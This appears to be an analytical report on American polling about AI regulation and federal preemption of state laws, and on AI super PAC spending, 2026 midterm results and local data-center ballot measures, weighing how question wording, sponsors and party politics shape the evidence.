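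TechNet's lack of an "unsure" option can't explain the gap, because it would have led some undecided people to pick the states, raising the states' share. The gap is more likely because only TechNet offered a national policy as the alternative. Answers to each kind of question hardly changed between June and November, so public opinion doesn't seem to shift with the news.

In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, half of respondents chose the middle option of letting states regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation. Twenty percent would let states set their own rules without that limit, 16 percent would not let them regulate AI at all, and 14 percent were unsure. The middle option was the most common choice among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

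So 70 percent would let states act now, but most of them chose an option under which that authority ends when Congress acts. That fits poorly with the Demand Progress finding that most voters preferred a federal minimum that states could add to. Both polls have weaknesses on this question. The AI Policy Institute had just asked many questions about federal safety reviews, and its middle option didn't specify how strong the federal law would be. Demand Progress had just asked several questions that tied preemption to Trump and the Republicans, and only 1,529 of its 2,257 respondents answered this one. The polls are therefore much better evidence of public opinion on a moratorium than on a law like the FRONTIER Act.

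The AI Policy Institute also showed how much people's answers can depend on the alternative they are offered. It asked the same people to choose between three approaches, two at a time. These included a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's and "guardrails", meaning required safety and security measures for advanced models.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Unsure |
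|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Ban or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63 percent chose a ban, and an opponent that only 21 percent did. The same caution applies to very high support for guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports 81 percent support in states with competitive Senate races, but the only alternative it mentions is no regulation.

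### Sponsors and counterarguments

Groups with a position on blocking state laws sponsored nearly every poll on the subject. The head of Common Sense Media cited his group's poll as one of three reasons to drop the moratorium. The AI Policy Institute says its purpose is to educate people about the urgent need for public oversight of AI.

TechNet's polls show how a sponsor can raise measured support by presenting its arguments first. In November, TechNet asked its main question, then about a dozen others, then the main question again. Almost all the questions in between were about the drawbacks of state laws or the benefits of a national one. Support for a national policy rose from 71 to 75 percent. The June poll had shown a similar rise, and Moore (2025), TechNet's president, cited the higher figure as the public's view. Still, the exaggeration is fairly small. If about a dozen prompts moved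 only 4 or 5 percent of people, the arguments weren't very persuasive, and the wording of the original question mattered far more.

TechNet also altered a finding in its summary. In the survey, 68 percent of voters agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities and "should not set national security standards" for AI. The summary leaves out the word "national", which makes it sound as if voters objected to any state security rule.

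Polls by groups that favor regulation find the most support when the questions leave out opposing arguments. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82 to 86 percent of respondents agreed with three one-sided statements, including one that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Support ranged from 55 to 70 percent for policies that the pollsters presented with critics' objections. These policies differed from the proposals in the one-sided statements, so the objections may not explain the whole gap.

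Comparing several questions about the same policy is a better test. The institute asked four questions about government safety testing or review of advanced models, each mentioning an argument against it, such as red tape or slower innovation. Support ranged from 59 to 69 percent. In the Maryland survey, a large majority also supported testing after reading arguments against it. Counterarguments seem to reduce support for safety rules but still leave a majority in favor.

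Possible bias from poll sponsors is less of a concern for AI regulation in general, because pollsters with no known stake also find majority support for it. In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters want new AI regulations.

### What people know, and how many are unsure

Most people know little about the laws, including most of the Massachusetts voters who supported a frontier law. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites studies suggesting that people also know little about measures such as the European Union's AI Act, and that support depends partly on how the regulation is framed.

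Limited evidence suggests that people become more supportive of regulation as they learn more about AI itself, which would make low public knowledge less of a problem. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who knew more about AI supported regulation more. Experience with AI, however, may go with lower support. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 63 percent of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Neither comparison shows how reading SB 53 would affect people's views.

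Many respondents answer "unsure," but not enough to overturn the majority against preemption. In the poll behind the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*, opponents would still lead by 57 percent to 43 if every unsure respondent came to support preemption. On the same assumption, supporters of state laws would lead by only 52 percent to 47 in the Demand Progress poll.

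Unsure respondents matter more when pollsters ask which level of government should lead. A third of Annenberg's respondents were unsure, including 42 percent of those who hadn't recently used AI. A federal law or a well-publicized state law could easily shape their views.

### What survey experiments show

In a survey experiment, researchers vary a question's wording at random and compare the answers to see which part of the wording people respond to. This is hard to tell from an ordinary poll because everyone gets the same question.

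Lundgren and Tallberg ran the most informative recent one in December 2025, with 14,239 adults, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in workplaces, policing or war. They then chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals that varied in three ways:

- whether the aim was innovation or safety;
- whether government or technology companies were in charge;
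- whether the rules were national or international.

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56 percent of the time versus 44 percent. The other two features, government or company control and national or international rules, had about a quarter of that effect. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also preferred government control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

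The 12-point gap can't be compared directly with the large majorities in ordinary polls, though it looks much weaker. If the researchers assigned each feature independently, both proposals had the same aim in about half the pairs, and those pairs can't show which aim people preferred. In the other half, the safety proposal must have won about 62 percent of the time, because (50 + 62) ÷ 2 = 56. That is still well short of 80 percent, partly because people were also weighing other features.

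The study didn't cover state laws, and it isn't clear whether any experiment has, for example by telling half the respondents that a safety rule came from their state and the other half that it came from Congress. TechNet's November poll may come closest, because it worded one question two ways. TechNet asked about half of its respondents whether they agreed that "individual states" should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country, and 64 percent agreed while 17 percent disagreed. It asked the others about "large states like California or Texas", and 60 percent agreed while 23 percent disagreed. If the split was random, naming two real states made people slightly more willing to defend state power, though TechNet probably hoped for the opposite. The increase in disagreement is larger than chance would usually produce.

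By contrast, mentioning China could weaken support for restrictions. An older study by America's New Majority Project found this effect when it raised the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, although only a minority still favored rapid development.

### When a question names a cost

It is easy to support a safety rule that seems to have no downside. Fox News has asked voters to choose between careful AI development and staying ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*), and between protecting the public and promoting innovation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) set jobs against international competition. *Trump and AI* (2026) simply asked 1,007 likely voters which they prioritized.

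| Date | Source | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Balara | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| March 2026 | Blue Rose Research | Help for workers who lose jobs to AI, even if it limits company profits, or incentives to outcompete the world, even if jobs disappear | 58% help, 20% incentives, 22% unsure |
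| May 2026 | Balara | Protecting the public or promoting innovation | 80% protecting, 19% innovation |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | More federal safety review, or no new requirements so that companies can develop AI quickly | 69% review, 19% no new requirements, 12% unsure |
| September 2026 | *Trump and AI* | Safety or innovation | 76% safety, 12% innovation, 11% unsure |

Respondents favored safety or protection by a wide margin every time. The May Fox News poll deserves particular weight because it drew its sample at random from a national voter file and Fox has no obvious stake in AI law. Even among Republicans, 77 percent put protecting the public first.

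But "innovation" is vague, and most people don't expect to lose anything from having less of it. Blue Rose named a more concrete drawback and found a smaller majority, though that drawback fell on technology companies. None of the five questions asked whether people would accept higher prices, a longer wait for a useful product or less privacy.

Leaving burdens on the respondent out of a poll question matters more for some laws than for others. A handful of companies bear nearly all the direct costs of a frontier law like SB 53, so a question that mentions no such burden is fairly realistic. But California's SB 1119 may require adults to prove their age before using a chatbot. A fair poll on it would mention the age checks, and support could well be lower.

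Young adults' support for regulation looks weaker or stronger depending on the question, so one question is not enough to judge it. In the May Fox News poll, only 66 percent of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88 percent of those 65 and over. But in Annenberg's summer survey, adults under 30 were the most likely age group to say the government had done too little to regulate AI, at 74 percent. Annenberg's sample of adults under 30 was small, but the comparison suggests that many young people want both more regulation and more innovation.

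### How much people care

In the May Fox News poll, 77 percent of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but almost nobody mentions the subject without a prompt. Gallup asks adults every month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. According to Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), "advancement of computers/technology" reached 1 percent in April and stayed below half a percent in every other month from January to July. Gallup's running record, *Most Important Problem*, shows no real rise into the autumn.

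Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it might count someone who worries about losing a job to AI under unemployment. But AI also ranks low when pollsters include it in a list of issues. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4 percent of likely voters called AI the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country, while 45 percent chose the cost of living.

AI looks somewhat less minor when compared with other well-known issues. In Puck's poll, abortion and gun rights each got 2 percent, and climate change and the environment got 6 percent. Blue Rose ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported from Blue Rose's polling that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion.

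By the autumn, AI was still far from the top of voters' priorities. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. An AP-NORC survey described in *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI.

### Whether opinion is changing

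Support for regulation seems to have grown quickly and then leveled off. According to Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Show Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, YouGov found in September 2024 that 72 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry, up 15 points from a similar poll a year earlier. In April 2025, 69 percent told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. Annenberg asked a very similar question in the summer of 2026 and found 68 percent.

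Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart, so it offers the best evidence of how individuals' views changed. The share who said the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.7, so there may have been no real change. Opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose by 12.5 points, which is far too much to be chance.

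A total can stay stable even if many people change their minds, as long as they do so in opposite directions. Annenberg therefore calculated how closely each person's second answer matched the first, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The result was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centers. The result for how often people said they used AI was only 0.66, so their views on AI's effect on the country were about as consistent as their descriptions of their own habits. That is a good sign that these are real opinions, but Annenberg didn't publish the figure for its question on regulation.

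### Broad but shallow, or hardening

One argument that support is shallow is that AI is a low priority for most voters. If most of them are thinking about prices, a legislator who weakens an AI law will annoy few voters, while the companies it covers will follow the changes closely. Demand Progress found that 46 percent of voters would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who backed preemption, and 30 percent would be more likely. But asking about one issue in isolation makes it seem more important than it will be in an election.

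Voters also haven't decided which party stands for what on AI. In mid-September 2026, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans on AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. In Puck's poll, 22 percent had no opinion of Trump's handling of AI, while 3 percent had no opinion of his handling of the economy. In *Trump and AI*, 42 percent of Republicans were unsure about his handling of AI.

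Party leaders could still change people's minds about state AI laws. At the start of Demand Progress's poll, Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to say states should be allowed their own AI laws. After questions that linked preemption to Trump, Democrats were 23 points more likely to want states to be able to add to a federal minimum. The question had changed too, so party loyalty may explain only part of the wider gap.

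One argument that support is hardening is that majorities in both parties have backed safety rules through two years of industry and White House opposition. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's views of AI's risks predicted a preference for safety, but left-right ideology did not. They compare AI to nuclear energy, where opinion has responded strongly to major events. If the comparison holds, more incidents like the Hugging Face break-in would strengthen support, and years without serious harm might weaken it. Among likely voters, 74 percent told the AI Policy Institute that AI will become more important politically, and 15 percent said less important. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Schneier on Security, March 2026) made the same prediction as the majority.

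Public support for some binding rules on AI looks settled, since it has held up against counterarguments and across different sponsors and repeated surveys. Views on who should write the rules are much less settled. In 2026, opinion hardened most clearly against data centers, which people can oppose because of noise, electricity bills or water use without caring about AI safety. That opposition may turn into support for laws like SB 53, but no poll has yet shown that it does.

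## How AI regulation fared in elections and ballot measures

Polls show most voters want AI regulated, but few name it as a reason for their vote. In 2026 AI executives and companies spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. Some wanted to replace state AI laws with a lighter national standard, while others wanted stronger rules. Voters in dozens of towns and counties also decided whether to restrict data centers, the large computing sites that AI runs on.

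### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the money came from two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The Brockmans donated personally. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's frontier law that spring, while Leading the Future was trying to defeat a sponsor of New York's.

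Public First, which wants tighter rules, started a few months later as a counterweight. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to a linked nonprofit, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), although Sledge reports that the company barred the use of its money on elections. Each network has one arm that backs Democrats and one that backs Republicans.

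The groups that want more regulation spent more. Gage counts $72.3 million in spending on federal races through November 6. Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million of that, and Public First and smaller groups that also favor stronger rules spent $44.4 million. Sataua, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future began with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman withdrew another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

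### The race in New York's 12th district

The networks fought hardest over the Manhattan House seat of Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. Alex Bores, the state Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, lost the June 23 Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by about 39 percent to 35.

| Spending | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | About $8 million | Sataua |
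| Public First, for Bores | $13 million to $15 million | NOTUS (lower figure), Sataua (higher figure) |
| All groups favoring AI regulation, for Bores | $19 million | Rogelberg |
| Michael Bloomberg, for Lasher | $10 million | Rogelberg |

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counts Lasher's primary win among Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Hashim and Irwin note that he has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

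A voter who wanted strict AI laws could therefore have chosen Bores or Lasher. Their combined vote of about 74 percent doesn't show support for the RAISE Act either, because Lasher also campaigned on housing and the cost of living. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher was expected to win and had endorsements from Nadler, Governor Hochul and Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but the two sides were almost even if Bloomberg's $10 million is added to Leading the Future's $8 million.

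Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Axios that the attacks had backfired. Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin may be right, but the $19 million spent in Bores's favor could also explain much of his rise.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to expect an attack if they push for AI regulation without consulting the industry, and Public First wants them to expect help. So far there is little sign that Leading the Future's warning has made state legislators more cautious since June. The Massachusetts Senate voted for independent testing of frontier models in July, and California's legislature sent Governor Newsom a series of AI bills by September. Legislators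 had been working on these bills for months, so the effect may come later.

### The November results

Democrats won the midterm elections by a historic margin. They flipped more than 40 House seats, according to Gage. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) points to Democratic wins in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina. Almost any Republican in a close race was at risk of losing, regardless of who had paid for the ads.

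Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other general election contest. Sataua reports that its super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million, including money spent in her primary runoff. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Leading the Future also backed losing Republicans in Montana and North Carolina.

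| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Graham (R): up to $4.8 million | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (R): $590,000 | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (R): $509,000, in her primary | Buckhout lost, about 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (D): $260,000; Public First, for Scott Singer (R): $857,000 | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
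| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans (R): $600,000 | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques (R): $960,000, in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R): about $270,000 | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Public First did better. Five of the nine Public First candidates Gage names won: all four Democrats and one of the five Republicans. In the Florida race, where the networks backed opposite sides, Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one, but its Republican lost.

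The two networks' candidates in the table and on Gage's list include five Democrats, all of whom won, and eight Republicans, of whom only Ricketts won. If voters had been rewarding candidates for favoring AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. There are too few candidates to rule out a modest effect, but party affiliation explains the results well enough without one.

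Ricketts's win is also hard to attribute to AI-related spending. White reports that Public First supported him in his primary, and that the crypto industry spent $13.5 million against his opponent in the general election.

Two smaller groups saw every candidate they opposed lose. Tomorrow Together, co-led by a former Harris campaign official, opposed six candidates, and Guardrails Alliance, which gets money from AI workers and teachers' unions, opposed five. Gage calls this "11 for 11", but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so there were ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the groups' money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

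### How safe seats inflate a win rate

Super PACs often advertise the share of their candidates who won. They can raise that share by spending small amounts on candidates who are almost certain to win. A network that backs 45 such candidates and five in close races can lose all five and still report a 90 percent success rate.

The clearest real case is Fairshake, a crypto-funded network that was the model for Leading the Future. A spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake had won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 close ones (56 percent).

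Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had together spent much more on primaries: $50.7 million, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

Spending in a safe seat may still help a donor, because the winner will vote on AI bills and may remember who helped. But it doesn't show what voters think of the donor's cause, and sometimes the spending has little connection to that cause. Hashim and Irwin point out that Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

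The network's critics have been inconsistent about which seats to exclude as safe. Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, while Hashim counts only one such race, in South Carolina. Both leave out Moskowitz, who won by about five points, close to Graham's margin of defeat. A fair count would use ratings made before the election, because otherwise a seat can look competitive only because the incumbent lost it. With Moskowitz included, Leading the Future won one competitive race in four, which is still a poor record.

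### Legislators who wrote state AI laws

Several legislators behind state AI bills ran for higher office in 2026, and most of them won. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in San Francisco. Public First had given at least $3 million to a super PAC that supported him, according to Hashim and Irwin. Rutinel, who unseated Evans in Colorado, had sponsored the state's 2024 act on automated decisions.

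Doug Fiefia's win in Utah is more informative, because he is a Republican who defied the White House over his frontier AI bill. Axios reports that he criticized AI super PACs and wealthy technology donors during his state Senate campaign, won in June, and plans to keep working on AI policy.

Fortune (2026) described mixed results for AI and crypto money in the March primaries in Illinois. State Representative La Shawn Ford, who had supported state rules for both industries, won a House primary despite $2.5 million in crypto spending against him and was elected in November, according to White.

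These wins make it hard to argue that sponsoring an AI law ends a political career. Bores was the exception, and he lost narrowly to a co-sponsor of his own bill. The wins don't show that AI laws attract votes, because San Francisco would have elected a Democrat in any case and 2026 was an easy year for Democrats elsewhere.

State legislatures write these laws, but less is known about the money in their races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that super PACs on both sides of the debate were trying to influence state contests. Meta had set up its own super PACs for state races in 2025. The totals of $72.3 million and $79 million cover only federal races. A few hundred thousand dollars can matter far more in a state legislative race than in a Senate race, so an industry that mainly wanted to stop state laws might get more for its money there.

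### Whether AI influenced people's votes

According to Gage, 56 percent of people in NBC's exit poll said AI and data centers were a major or crucial influence on their vote. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in a *New York Times*/Siena poll shortly before the election, fewer than 0.5 percent named either one as the most important issue.

Both figures can be right, because a voter can call many issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than cited AI. The 56 percent figure also combines AI with data centers and doesn't show which way the issue swayed voters. It could include people who were angry about electricity prices, feared losing their jobs or wanted the tax revenue from a local data center, but had no view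 on safety frameworks or incident reports.

Candidates' advertising is further evidence, since campaigns usually test messages before paying to broadcast them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic ads about holding technology companies accountable, at an estimated cost of $60 million. It found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and has an interest in reporting a large number, but Hashim and colleagues also report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending.

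Tech Oversight found that these ads usually tied technology companies and data centers to living costs or to corruption in Washington. Most weren't about AI safety. The Democrats' House campaign committee also posts suggested messages online for outside groups to use. Hashim and colleagues cite a Tech Oversight analysis that found almost half of the suggested messages for key battleground races mentioned AI and data centers. These messages focused particularly on Republicans who had backed tax breaks for data center developers.

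One exception was an ad in Montana that featured the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Another was an ad by Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, about his lawsuit against OpenAI. His ad was more closely connected to state law than most, because attorneys general enforce so much of it.

### Ballot measures

A statewide vote on an AI safety law would be better evidence of public support than any of these races, and California nearly held one. In October 2025, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act. OpenAI proposed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two agreed on a joint version, which they later put on hold. The legislature passed many of the same protections in SB 1119, which was faster than a ballot measure but didn't show how many voters supported them.

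The direct votes in November were about data centers. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, according to Gage. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. For example, Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban on data centers into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large data center companies that seek tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

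These results were lopsided and came from places with very different politics. Merchant sees them as a defeat for AI and technology billionaires as well as for data centers. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that companies had underestimated public anger at data center construction and at AI systems that "no one asked for". Some people probably used the measures to vote against AI because they had no other way to.

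A resident can oppose a data center without having an opinion on whether OpenAI should publish a safety framework. The data center may raise electricity bills, use scarce water or cover farmland, and the resident would have the same objections if it stored bank records. People can also want strict AI safety rules and welcome a data center for its tax revenue. In Annenberg's 2026 survey, opposition to local data centers rose sharply over a few months while support for regulating AI hardly changed.

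The 41 places also don't represent the country as a whole. Some of the measures responded to particular projects, and such measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already upset. A vote in Edgewater shows what its residents want near their homes. In Utah, where a proposed data center had become a major controversy, Representative Blake Moore declined to oppose it outright. He won his June primary against a challenger who had attacked that position, according to Axios.

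The data center measures also do not conflict with President Trump's plan to override state AI laws, because the plan leaves data centers largely to the states. A voter could therefore support both a local ban on data centers and federal preemption of SB 53.

### How the networks explained the results

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. The results did hurt Leading the Future, which set out to make politicians afraid of regulating AI. Members of Congress have less reason to fear it after its losses, and Hashim expects this to make strong federal legislation easier to pass. But the Republicans Public First backed also lost, so the results are much better evidence that Leading the Future's spending failed than that voters wanted what Public First was offering.

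Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said before the election that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even if they are few. Hashim and colleagues compare AI to abortion and gun safety, which can swing elections without being among most voters' top concerns.

This is plausible, but the number of voters who put AI first was still too small in 2026. In the *New York Times*/Siena poll of battleground states, fewer than 1 percent of voters put AI or data centers first. If 1 percent of all voters switched from one candidate to the other, the gap would change by 2 points. Graham lost by 4.4 points and Buckhout by about 3.3, so a switch of that size would not have changed either result. AI could have had a larger effect by adding to voters' anger about prices or corruption, but it would be difficult to say how much of that effect was due to AI.

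Before the election, industry-backed groups argued that AI doesn't decide people's votes and that safety groups would take credit for Democratic wins. They were largely right about both. But if voters don't much care about AI regulation, politicians have little to fear from supporting it, which undermines Leading the Future's strategy. After the election, the network told Politico that "2028 will show who actually cares", Gage reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan.

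Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". South Carolina is its best example, because Andrews used the industry's support for Graham against her. But Democrats also won a Senate seat in Texas, where White lists crypto spending but no AI money. A better test would compare each candidate who took AI money with similar candidates of the same party who didn't, adjusting for how their districts usually vote. With so few candidates in close races, even that comparison could detect only a large effect.
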